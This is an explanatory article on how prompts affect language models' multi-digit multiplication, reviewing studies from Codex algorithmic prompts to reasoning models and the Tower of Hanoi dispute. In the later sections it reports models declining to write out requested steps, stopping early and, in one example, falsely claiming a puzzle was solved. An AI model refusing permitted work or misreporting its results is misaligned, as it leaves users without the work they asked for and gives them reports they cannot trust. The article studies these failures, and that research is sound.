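ChatGPT's weights were the same in all four columns of the table, but its accuracy at four digits ranged from 1% to 72% depending only on the prompt. The model could multiply much more accurately than it did with plain examples, and more accurately than it did with this version of the algorithmic prompt.

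Chen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning, using the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. After scratchpad fine-tuning, the model got 55% of three-digit products right but only 1% of four-digit ones. With the Skills-in-Context prompt and no fine-tuning, it did slightly better on three-digit products (58%) and much better on four-digit ones (42.5%). The same prompt helped the weaker Llama-65B much less; that model got only 12% of four-digit products right.

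The small demonstration in *Large Language Models* used the same kind of prompt in 2026.

### Multiplication as repeated addition

Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't rely on memorized products. They prompted Codex to find the smaller of the two numbers and add up that many copies of the larger one. For 3 × 7, Codex works out 7 + 7 = 14 and then 14 + 7 = 21, using the column procedure each time.

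Multiplying by *m* this way takes *m* − 1 additions. This is manageable when one of the numbers is a single digit, as in the team's tests. For 128 × 367, it would take 127 additions, while adding the partial products takes two.

The prompt had four worked examples: two additions of two numbers, one addition of three numbers, and 3 × 7. The test answers had two to ten digits. The prompt did much better than plain examples or chain of thought, even though those prompts let Codex multiply directly, which is an easier task.

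This is in some ways better evidence that Codex was using the procedure in the prompt than the 79.7% is, because the working contains no products it could recall. But the comparison covers only questions whose working fitted in the context window, so it leaves out many of the longest ones.

When the team removed the addition examples from the prompt and left only the example of the new task, accuracy was much lower. The remaining example includes two additions, 7 + 7 and 14 + 7, but they are too short to show much about adding long numbers. Rewriting the two-number additions in the format of the three-number one made little difference. Codex could apparently learn addition from one set of examples and use it inside a procedure shown in another.

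A simpler explanation for at least part of this effect is that the reduced prompt had fewer examples of any kind. When Zhou and colleagues removed the two addition examples from their prompt for addition and subtraction, Codex got worse at subtraction. When they replaced them with two more subtraction examples, its accuracy rose again. So the number of worked examples mattered there, but the paper describes no similar check for repeated addition.

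### Two ways round the context window

Repeated addition fills the window quickly, because the working for every addition stays in the text. Zhou and colleagues tried two remedies.

The first was to restart Codex with the original prompt and question, followed by only its last completed step. Codex then correctly answered a significant portion of the unfinished questions. Accuracy over the whole test was still well below accuracy on the questions Codex had finished in one pass. This is partly to be expected, since the unfinished questions were longer.

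The second remedy was to use two copies of the model, as the team did for word problems. The first copy turns a multiplication into a series of additions and marks each one for the second copy, which does the addition and returns only the answer. For 3 × 7, the first copy's text contains 7 + 7 = 14 and 14 + 7 = 21, but none of the column steps.

This worked better than restarting. Accuracy on the full test was comparable to the single copy's accuracy on only the questions that fit in its window. One multiplication example with a two-digit answer was enough for tests with answers of up to ten digits. Both copies had the same weights, so the improvement came entirely from dividing up the text.

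*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this idea much further. It describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in more than a million steps without a mistake. The system made separate model calls for each step and chose what to do next by a vote among them.

### What happens to word problems

Arithmetic is often part of a larger problem, and the detailed procedure had a drawback in that setting. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 108 school word problems that needed only addition. Their prompt had eight worked solutions, two that wrote out additions in full with the column procedure and six that gave the sums directly. Each solution began with a flag showing which kind it was, so the team could ask for either kind by putting its flag after the test question.

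Codex got much worse at solving the problems when the flag asked for the column procedure, but with direct sums its accuracy was almost the same as with a prompt that didn't contain the procedure. So having the procedure in the prompt did little harm by itself, and accuracy fell only when Codex had to write it out in the middle of a solution. Codex usually followed the flag, using the procedure in 86% of solutions when told to and in none when not told to.

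The team called this effect interference. They suggested that setting up a word problem relies on knowledge from training, while the column procedure requires following the prompt strictly, and that these two demands conflict. Codex may also have lost track of the problem because the column steps put so much text between one line of reasoning and the next. Asking it to write a short plan first recovered some of the lost accuracy, which fits either explanation. The procedure offered little benefit on these problems because their answers averaged only 2.4 digits.

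It was more useful on the harder word problems described earlier, whose answers averaged 7.2 digits. Giving the additions to a second copy of the model about doubled overall accuracy on those problems. Zhou and Sedghi later summarized the improvement as 2.3 times, which doesn't match the paper's figures.

Codex also set up fewer of those problems correctly when it had to mark the additions. In a workshop version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the markers disrupted the flow of ordinary language, and that fine-tuning on text with the markers might help. But the test had only about 50 problems, so the 13-point drop could easily be chance and is weak evidence that the markers did any harm. The main evidence for interference is the single-prompt test, which had twice as many problems and, according to the team, a significant loss of accuracy.

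## Multiplication prompts for reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues wrote their prompts for a model that rarely got a long product right without them. Newer models tend to write out some working when given a product to calculate, and some that Baherwani and colleagues tested did so even when told not to. These models therefore have less to learn from a detailed prompt, but it can still change which version of the method they use and how they lay out the work.

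### Chat models in 2023 and 2024

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that when asked directly for the product of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew, up to the five-digit limit of the tests.

Dziri and colleagues then tried two kinds of prompt. The first describes long multiplication in a short paragraph and adds solved questions without working, such as 22 × 2 = 44. Accuracy still fell to nearly zero on the larger problems. The second works through 35 × 90 in numbered sentences that name each digit by its place and state each product and carry. They call this a scratchpad, but it is closer to an algorithmic prompt because it explains its steps. They tried wordier and terser versions and kept the one that worked best. This version raised accuracy, but the gain shrank to zero as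 the problems grew. They concluded that step-by-step instructions cannot overcome a basic limitation of models that write one token after another.

Their example weakens this conclusion because it never shows how to add two long numbers with carries. Since 90 ends in a zero, one of the two partial products is 0, and the final addition is just 0 + 3150. Zhou and colleagues wrote out such additions in full, and most of their gain probably came from doing so. A prompt that leaves the addition to the model is likely to fail on long numbers whether or not the model has the limitation that Dziri and colleagues describe.

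Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) spread the work over several calls to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models*. One call splits the problem, separate calls solve the pieces, and a last call combines the results. If a piece is still too large, the system splits it again.

Multiplication suits this approach because no partial product depends on another. Suppose a model needs 100 tokens of working for each of four partial products. If it computes them one after another in the same text, each token follows an average of about 200 tokens of earlier working. With separate calls, the average is about 50. Zhang and colleagues argue that less text means fewer chances for an early mistake to affect later steps.

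Their method beat every other prompt they tried on multiplication, including chain of thought, but on addition none of the step-by-step methods did significantly better than asking directly for the answer. They scored answers by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. So the results show that the answers came closer to the true products, but not how often they were exactly right.

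### Partial products and polynomials

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran a similar experiment on reasoning models. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek R1 multiply 7869 by numbers of increasing length, usually with 200 problems at each length. All three models could think at length before answering but were instructed in the prompts not to write code.

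The first prompt describes long multiplication in two short steps. The model has to multiply each digit of the smaller number by the larger number, adding zeros for place value, and then add up the results. One example shows the required output for 12 × 365, which lists the partial products 730 and 3650 and gives the answer 4380.

This prompt leaves many steps unexplained, such as how to multiply 9 by a 20-digit number or add four numbers of that length. Codex could not have followed such a prompt, because it became unreliable when multiplying a single digit by a number with more than three digits. A reasoning model can work out the missing steps in its thinking and then fill in the list.

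The second prompt uses polynomials instead of partial products. The number 34 is 3 × 10 + 4, which is the value of 3*x* + 4 when *x* is 10. In the same way, 25 is the value of 2*x* + 5. Multiplying the two polynomials gives

(3*x* + 4)(2*x* + 5) = 6*x*² + 23*x* + 20

The model writes the digits of 34 as P0=4 and P1=3, and those of 25 as Q0=5 and Q1=2. It then writes the coefficients of the product as R0=20, R1=23 and R2=6. Some coefficients are too large to be digits, so the model goes through them from R0 upwards, keeping the last digit of each total and carrying the rest:

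| Place | Coefficient | Total with carry | Digit to write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 × 5 = 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 23 | 23 + 2 = 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom row up, give 850.

The coefficient R*k* is the sum of all products P*n* × Q*m* where *n* + *m* = *k*. If *c* is the carry from the previous place, the digit to write is (R*k* + *c*) mod 10, and the next carry is (R*k* + *c*)/10, rounded down.

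These are the same digit products as in long multiplication, which carries within each partial product and again in the final addition. The polynomial method first adds up all the products for each place and then carries in a single pass at the end, so the carries are larger. When one of the numbers is 7869, a coefficient can be as large as 9 × (7 + 8 + 6 + 9) = 270 and a carry as large as 29, compared with at most 1 in Codex's additions.

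The second prompt also requires much longer output. One of the problems in the paper is 7869 × 611912436665956692. With the first prompt, the model would have to print four partial products and the answer. With the second, it has to print 65 labelled values before the answer: the 22 digits of the two numbers, 21 coefficients, and the 22 digits of the product.

Flash did better with the polynomial prompt than either Flash or Pro did with the first prompt. Raju and Netrapalli plot the results without listing them, but the parameters of their fitted curves imply that on ten-digit numbers, Flash would get about 32% right with the first prompt and about 97% with the polynomial prompt, while Pro would get about 72% with the first prompt. They did not try the polynomial prompt on Pro or DeepSeek R1.

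### Why labelling the digits might help

Raju and Netrapalli designed the polynomial prompt to test their explanation of the errors. They think models go wrong because they attend partly to tokens that don't matter for the current step. Long numbers make this worse because they repeat the same ten digits. A label on each digit could help the model find the right one.

The number 611912436665956692 contains six 6s, three of them in a row. Those three are in places 7, 8 and 9, counting the units as place 0. To work out R9, the model needs all three, along with the 5 in place 6. In the plain number, only their positions tell the 6s apart. In the polynomial format, they appear as Q7=6, Q8=6 and Q9=6. The model can then choose pairs whose labels add up to 9, which gives

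9 × 6 + 6 × 6 + 8 × 6 + 7 × 5 = 173

Labels save the model from counting along a row of digits. The lists that Codex copied out at every step did the same, but the model has to write the labelled digits only once.

The experiment does not show that the labels caused the improvement, because the polynomial prompt also uses a different method with smaller steps. It includes a warning that converting between numbers and polynomials is error-prone, and an instruction to check for missing or repeated digits. A better test would add labels to the partial-product prompt and change nothing else. Flash could also have used some other method in its thinking, since the prompt controls only what the model prints.

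As in the 2022 test, one of the numbers was always short, so each coefficient was a sum of at most four products. For two 20-digit numbers, the middle coefficient would be a sum of 20 products and could be as large as 1,620, so the method may not work as well.

### Named skills and a fixed layout

Two smaller experiments used models that do not think at length before answering. The first, a demonstration in *Large Language Models*, used Qwen-2.5 3B, a small model that already does long multiplication without a detailed prompt. When told only to calculate 473 × 45, it wrote the correct partial products, 2365 and 18920, but added them incorrectly, getting 21385 instead of 21285.

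The detailed prompt defines four skills: splitting a number into digits, counting the entries in a list, multiplying two single digits, and adding several numbers. It includes the whole single-digit multiplication table. It then works out 184 × 67, naming the skills as it uses them. It splits 184 into 100, 80 and 4, and 67 into 60 and 7. Multiplying each part of one by each part of the other gives 6000, 700, 4800, 560, 240 and 28. The prompt adds these one at a time, with running totals of 6700, 11500, 12060, 12300 and 12328.

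With this prompt, the model got 473 × 45 right. The method replaces one addition of two long numbers with five additions, but most of the numbers are round and so easier to add.

On 874 × 25, however, the model correctly answered 21850 without the prompt but gave 6128 with it. Counting the three products described earlier, the model got four out of five right with the prompt and two without it. Five products are too few to show how much the prompt helps in general.

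In those runs, the model always picked the most probable next token. When the researchers added some randomness and ran 378 × 64 five times each way, the model was right four times without the prompt and all five times with it. In one correct run without the prompt, it wrote out the partial products. In a run that went wrong, it wrote that it was using a calculator and gave 24048 with no working. So even for a model this small, the prompt may help partly by making sure it writes out the steps at all.

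Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used a fixed layout for products of two two-digit numbers. Their prompt shows 39 × 44 as a school exercise, with the partial products 156 and 1560, their sum, 1716, and then the final answer. The model has to fill in the same layout for a new problem. Before any further training, and with thinking switched off for the Qwen models, accuracy was:

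| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 |

These are low scores for such short multiplications, and many of the errors seem to come from the addition. For 62 × 79, Qwen3-8B wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. The two partial products did not add up to the final answer in about 18% of its solutions, and its overall error rate was about 24%. The layout shows where to write the sum but gives no rule for carrying, which Zhou and colleagues spelled out most carefully.

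Llama 3.1 8B got 34.7% of the problems right, but in about 80% of its solutions the partial products did not add up to the answer. Some of its correct answers must therefore have come with working that did not lead to them.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the models used their written working. Partway through a solution, they changed each of the two partial products separately, by between 1 and 9, and checked whether the sum changed to match in either case. It did in 66.3% of Qwen3-8B's solutions and 45.6% of Qwen3-14B's. The larger model was more accurate but relied less on the partial products it had written, possibly because it had memorized more two-digit products.

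They did not report how the same models do with a bare request, so their figures don't show how much the layout helped.

### Whether detailed prompts still help

The benefit seems to depend on how well a model already does without the prompt. Raju and Netrapalli directly compared a bare request with a spelled-out procedure, but only for addition. Their bare prompt gives the two numbers and the format for the answer. The detailed one has seven steps: split both numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, carry, reverse the result and join it into a number. It avoids the word "addition" to make the model less likely to fall back on a method it learned in training.

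The procedure made Flash and DeepSeek R1 more accurate. For 20-digit numbers, the fitted curves imply that accuracy rose from about 50% to 79% for Flash and from about 45% to 95% for R1. Pro's results with the bare request were too erratic for the curve to fit, perhaps because Pro used different methods for different lengths. The procedure made Pro's errors more regular, but the fitted values don't suggest that it made Pro more accurate.

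In early runs of the same experiment, the example in the bare prompt contained a typo, but Flash and Pro did about as well as they did after the researchers corrected it. This suggests that these models depend less on their examples than Codex did, since its accuracy dropped to nearly zero when every step in its examples contained an error. The comparison is loose because the Gemini example showed only an answer, without steps. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that one example may not matter much for a task already covered in training.

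Prompts have little room to improve the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in the original tests by Balter and colleagues, which went up to 100 on their difficulty measure. GPT-5.4's accuracy on typed numbers had fallen to 50% by a difficulty of about 69, only slightly harder than multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros. On harder problems, Gemini began to make mistakes at around 360, the difficulty of multiplying two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It wrote at least ten times as much as the other models, so its accuracy probably came from long working that it produced on its own. No prompt could have raised the scores of the four models that got everything right in Mohsenvand's test.

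Methods that split a problem into parts may have lost some of their value for the same reason. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) notes that many divide-and-conquer schemes predate reasoning models, which can often split up a problem themselves. It suggests that these schemes may now be more useful for making models reliable on longer tasks.

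A prescribed method can also conflict with the one a model would normally use. Balter and colleagues measured how readily two Qwen3-VL models would continue from short descriptions of different methods. Both favoured splitting a number by place value, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36. Column multiplication was the poorest match for the larger model. The measure depends partly on wording, so it doesn't prove that the models multiply by splitting numbers.

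The team then trained small add-ons for both models, each on roughly 1,000 worked solutions that used a single method. In 864 comparisons, the add-ons turned 5 wrong answers into right ones and 230 right answers into wrong ones. This is only indirect evidence about prompts, because the add-ons change how the model computes. Another add-on, trained only on the general style of worked solutions, also mostly did harm, so the choice of method may not have been the problem.

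No published test seems to compare a bare request with a spelled-out procedure on the current frontier models, using the same products and no tools. A benefit would be most likely to show at lengths where a model has just begun to fail. Labelled digits might help Gemma 4 31B, for example, which finished its 20-digit products in Mohsenvand's test but got most of them wrong. A prompt that makes a model write more could lower the scores of GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss-120b, which mostly ran out of tokens.

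## How models depart from the prescribed steps

Even when a prompt spells out every step of a multiplication, the model's output may not match the prescribed procedure. In 128 × 367, for example, a model might copy the partial product 2936 as 2396, leave out the row for the 2, or announce an answer after the first row. It might also work out 130 × 367 and subtract 734, which gives the right product by the wrong method. Checking only the final answer would miss this change of method and would not show which of the other departures had caused a wrong answer.

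### Copying mistakes

The most detailed record of such errors comes from addition. Zhou and colleagues checked each operation Codex performed when adding with their algorithmic prompt. The table gives the share of questions in which Codex got each operation right, first for all questions and then for those it answered wrongly. The percentages imply 78 wrong answers.

| Operation | All questions (%) | Wrong answers only (%) |
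|---|---|---|
| Copy the second number's remaining digits | 97.88 | 46.15 |
| Count the second number's digits | 99.04 | 75.64 |
| Copy the answer so far | 99.14 | 78.21 |
| Split the second number into a list | 99.19 | 79.49 |
| Copy the first number's remaining digits | 99.55 | 88.46 |
| Count the first number's digits | 99.55 | 88.46 |
| Split the first number into a list | 99.60 | 89.74 |
| Put the new digit into the answer | 99.65 | 91.03 |
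| Work out the new carry | 99.80 | 94.87 |
| Copy the previous carry | 100 | 100 |
| Add the two digits and the carry | 100 | 100 |

Codex never got a digit sum such as 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 wrong. Its most common mistake was miscopying the second number's remaining digits, which happened in 42 of the 78 wrong answers. It miscopied the first number's remaining digits in only 9. Codex also had more trouble counting the second number's digits and splitting the number, and the paper doesn't explain why.

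The first error in a sum usually came early, even though the later columns of a long sum go beyond anything in the examples. Zhou and colleagues point out that the early steps have the most digits left to copy. If every column had carried the same small risk, the first errors would have been spread almost evenly along the working, so this pattern suggests that long lists were the problem. Some of these early errors may come from counting and splitting the numbers, which Codex did at the start of each sum.

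Writing out the lists still helped Codex overall, but it meant copying the same digits many times without a slip.

Zhou and colleagues published no such table for multiplication, where Codex got about a fifth of the seven-digit answers wrong. Multiplication uses the same column addition, so Codex can miscopy in the same ways and has more chances to do so. It also relies on products that Codex recalled in one step, such as 8 × 367 = 2936. Nobody has reported how many of the wrong answers came from incorrect products and how many from miscopying.

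### Missing steps and early answers

A model that miscopies a digit still follows the prescribed steps, but with a wrong digit. On longer procedures, some models also write fewer steps than the prompt asks for or never give an answer. Panda and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones, which includes both kinds of failure.

Each of their procedures starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step combines two earlier values. One example starts with 8 and 7:

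- S3 = S1 + S2 = 15
- S4 = S3 − S2 = 8
- S5 = S4 − S2 = 1
- S6 = S4 − S2 = 1
- S7 = S2 + S5 = 8

The answer is the last value, 8. The team generated 55,000 problems like this and gave them to 15 open-weight models. Counting only the first answer in each output, overall accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral 7B to 60.0% for gpt-oss-120b.

Accuracy also dropped by about 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. Long multiplication similarly requires the model to use older results, because it needs the first partial product for the final addition, after it has worked out all the others.

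The models had to put their answers between two tags. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. It fell by 61 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and by 13 for gpt-oss-120b. Average accuracy fell by 43 points over the same range, so missing answers can explain at most a little over half of the decline. A tight output limit probably wasn't the main cause, because the team allowed 32,768 tokens and, if a model reached that limit without a correct answer, reran the problem with the model's full context window.

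To detect skipped steps, Panda and colleagues counted the numbered steps in each output. As the number of prescribed steps rose from 5 to 95, the share of outputs with exactly the right number fell by about 23 percentage points on average, and outputs with too few became more common. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell by 54 points. The count relies on labels such as "Step 4", so it would omit any step that a model carried out without labelling it. It also doesn't distinguish between skipping steps in the middle and stopping early.

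Some outputs gave the answer before the working. On the example above, Mistral 7B first answered 12, then worked through all the steps correctly and reached 8, but gave 12 again as its final answer. Corrections were very rare. Counting a problem as solved if any answer in the output was right raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points.

gpt-oss-120b often answered almost at once without showing any steps, even though it was the most accurate model in the test. It is a reasoning model, so it may have done the steps in thinking that the count didn't include. The prompt also gave contradictory instructions, to show every intermediate step and to output only the tagged answer. A model that gave just a number was therefore following one instruction and disobeying the other.

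The arithmetic in these procedures is often much harder than in long multiplication, where a digit product plus its carry never exceeds 89. In the procedures that only multiply, the numbers can grow at every step, and the largest result has 191 digits. The models had to match the correct answer to three decimal places. They did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Decimal inputs changed accuracy by only about two points on average, but division soon turns whole numbers into decimals. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both longer procedures and harder steps, and the models might have done much better on a 95-step procedure with small whole numbers.

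### A different method, or none

A model can also abandon the procedure and try another way to get the answer. An earlier example was the model that added in base 7 by converting to base 10 and back. In *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 25 models. They wrote more than 3,000 new problems covering 27 standard computer science algorithms. Each prompt named the algorithm to use and told the model not to run code.

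They sorted the errors into types, four of which involve ignoring the requested algorithm. Their problems don't include long multiplication, but each type has an obvious counterpart there:

| Type of error | What the model does | Counterpart in 128 × 367 |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force substitution | Tries every case instead of using the efficient method | Adds up 128 copies of 367 |
| Direct mathematical calculation | Skips the procedure and uses a formula or shortcut | Writes 46976 with no partial products |
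| Execution unwillingness | Explicitly refuses to carry out the detailed steps | States that the working is too long to write out |
| Random guess | Gives an answer with no basis, or changes to an unrelated method | Writes a number of about the right size |

The paper charts how common the errors were but gives no rates in its text for these four types. Sun and colleagues analysed only responses with a wrong final answer, so even exact rates would leave out cases where a model ignored the requested method but still got the right answer. They also used another model, o3, to label the errors. They call a refusal in a response "unwillingness", but this doesn't establish whether the model could have done the work.

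Ignoring the prescribed method can be sensible. One sample problem asks how many ways eight students of different heights can stand in rows of 6, 1 and 1, with heights decreasing from left to right and from back to front. The prompt requires dynamic programming, which builds up a solution from a table of answers to smaller problems. But if the rows line up on the left, the rules as printed allow only one arrangement, so a model can answer 1 without building a table.

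Sun and colleagues were more interested in models that start with the right method and then abandon it. In their example, a model sets up a correct dynamic programming table, writes "Wait, maybe there is a better solution", and starts again. They call this strategic over-exploration and describe it as relatively common in problems that need dynamic programming or similar methods.

Their explanation involves entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives each possible token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), the entropy is

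*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain, as with many of the numbers and brackets in a table. Sun and colleagues found many of these low-entropy tokens within ten tokens of words like "wait" and "but". They suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, has favoured less predictable text and so makes it harder for models to complete long stretches of routine working.

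If numbers and brackets make models more likely to change plan, column arithmetic should be especially vulnerable, since it consists almost entirely of them. But the evidence is weak, because written solutions to dynamic programming problems are full of numbers and brackets, which would appear near "wait" even if they had nothing to do with the change of plan.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that models fail even when given the procedure. It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles. The team, at Apple, published the paper in June 2025 and later revised it in response to critics.

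The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For three disks, the player moves the top two to the middle peg (three moves), moves the largest to the third peg (one move), and moves the other two on top of it (three moves). The same method works for any number of disks and takes 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

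The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight. Shojaee and colleagues then added the solution to the prompt as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers argued that carrying out a known method should take far less computation than discovering one, so the models must have trouble following the steps.

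The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the models may already have known the method, in which case the pseudocode added nothing new. To address this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, and found that the pseudocode didn't help there either.

The Checker Jumping test is less convincing than it sounds because the pseudocode only describes how to try possible moves one after another and back up from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the model still has to do most of the search.

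Neither prompt is much like an algorithmic prompt. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode calls itself repeatedly on smaller stacks, and the model has to track which calls are unfinished and where every disk is. The prompt has no worked example of the algorithm's steps and presents the algorithm only as something the model "can" use. The closest comparison from 2022 is the prompt that only explained how to add, which also produced poor results on long sums.

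Other critics thought the models could follow the steps but didn't write them all out. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, quoted an output from someone else's rerun of the puzzle, in which the model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later described the reply as intended satire, according to a post quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Some of the reply's points were still sound. Lawsen noted that another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution at the larger sizes in the original paper, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from the revised version.

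Lawsen's own arithmetic rules out running out of tokens as the explanation for models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. A move takes about 10 tokens, so the full list for eight disks takes about 2,550, and the models could write up to 64,000, enough for 12 disks. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that models' reasoning got shorter as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used a limit of 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and no output reached it.

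Lawsen concluded that models stop early by choice, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write, but this can't explain all the failures. A list that merely stopped too soon would contain only legal moves, yet with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Cutting the thinking short could still have contributed, since a model that hasn't tracked the disks carefully is more likely to make an illegal move in the final list.

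Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When the Apple team made DeepSeek R1 always pick the most probable token, it failed at eight disks. With normal sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, had to solve a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves. The model made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. After 40 more lines, many of them invalid, it wrote at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg. An automatic check would record only a failure, without distinguishing the illegal moves from the early stop and the false report of success.

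Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a small number of trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could have carried out every step themselves, as an algorithmic prompt for multiplication requires.

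### How one error leads to others

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. For example, if "river" is 45 and "chair" is −12, the total goes from 0 to 45 and then to 33.

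The seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the first experiment had to answer without thinking first. Nearly all were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

A small, constant chance of error at every step would explain some of this, but the chance of error rose as the conversation went on. The rise wasn't caused by one wrong total making every later total wrong, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

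The models might have done worse because the text was getting longer, or because it now contained their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with made-up ones that had a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the small models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the very large ones, did worse as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

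They suggest that it is a side effect of in-context learning. A model continues the pattern in its context, so if that pattern includes mistakes, more mistakes become likely. Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar in Codex when they put errors into its worked examples, though those errors came from the prompt and not from the model's own output.

Reasoning models did much better. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their training may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed their thinking from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer to their old answers in their new thinking. Removing earlier history also helped models without thinking, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to check their answers didn't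 fully solve the problem.

Thinking also let models do many more steps in a single turn. The team gave each model longer and longer lists of words to add up at once, to find the longest it could get right at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six words. With thinking, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. For comparison, multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 digit products, plus the additions. These are 2025 models, and the task is easier than multiplication in that the numbers can be added in any order.

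In a multiplication, the earlier mistakes are usually in the same output, a few lines up. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in past turns still hurt performance when models wrote out a chain of thought, though they didn't directly test errors within a single output. A miscopied digit in the first partial product could therefore make the final sum wrong and also make further slips more likely.

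This may be another reason Codex did better when a second copy of the model did the additions. The first copy had no faulty column steps to imitate, although a wrong result would still have gone into the next addition.

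## Why accuracy falls as the numbers get longer

A longer multiplication has more steps, so a model has more chances to make a mistake. The simplest explanation for falling accuracy is that every step has the same small risk of error, whatever happened before it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ.

If each product of two digits takes three steps, slightly more than Mohsenvand counted, multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 300 steps and multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes 1,200. A model that is 99.9% reliable at each step would multiply ten-digit numbers correctly about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰) and twenty-digit numbers about 30% of the time.

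Sinha and colleagues used this relationship to calculate that a model can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps before its chance of success drops to a chosen level *s*. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 690 at 99.9% and 6,900 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows about ten times as many steps.

A well-known argument that language models can never be reliable over long outputs uses the same arithmetic. With an error rate of 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that most tokens carry almost no risk, because the preceding text nearly determines them. In a written multiplication, that would apply to the labels and brackets but not to the digits and carries. This is a fair reason to expect fewer errors, but if the number of risky tokens grows in proportion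 to the length of the numbers, each added digit still cuts accuracy by the same factor as the one before.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools on three kinds of repetitive task: adding two numbers of equal length, moving every letter in a string one place along an alphabet, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions depending on the model and task, and then fell much faster than *p*ⁿ would. The team could reject the hypothesis of independent errors for all 19 curves.

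A steep fall in accuracy doesn't quite rule out independent errors, because the working may grow faster than the answer. In Codex's additions, the number of copied digits grew with the square of the numbers' length, so a constant risk of error per copied digit would also produce a similarly steep fall. Hou and colleagues measured only the length of the answers, and the thinking behind them may have grown faster. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence against a constant risk. In their running-total task, every turn was equally hard, but models still made more mistakes on later turns.

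### Small errors in attention

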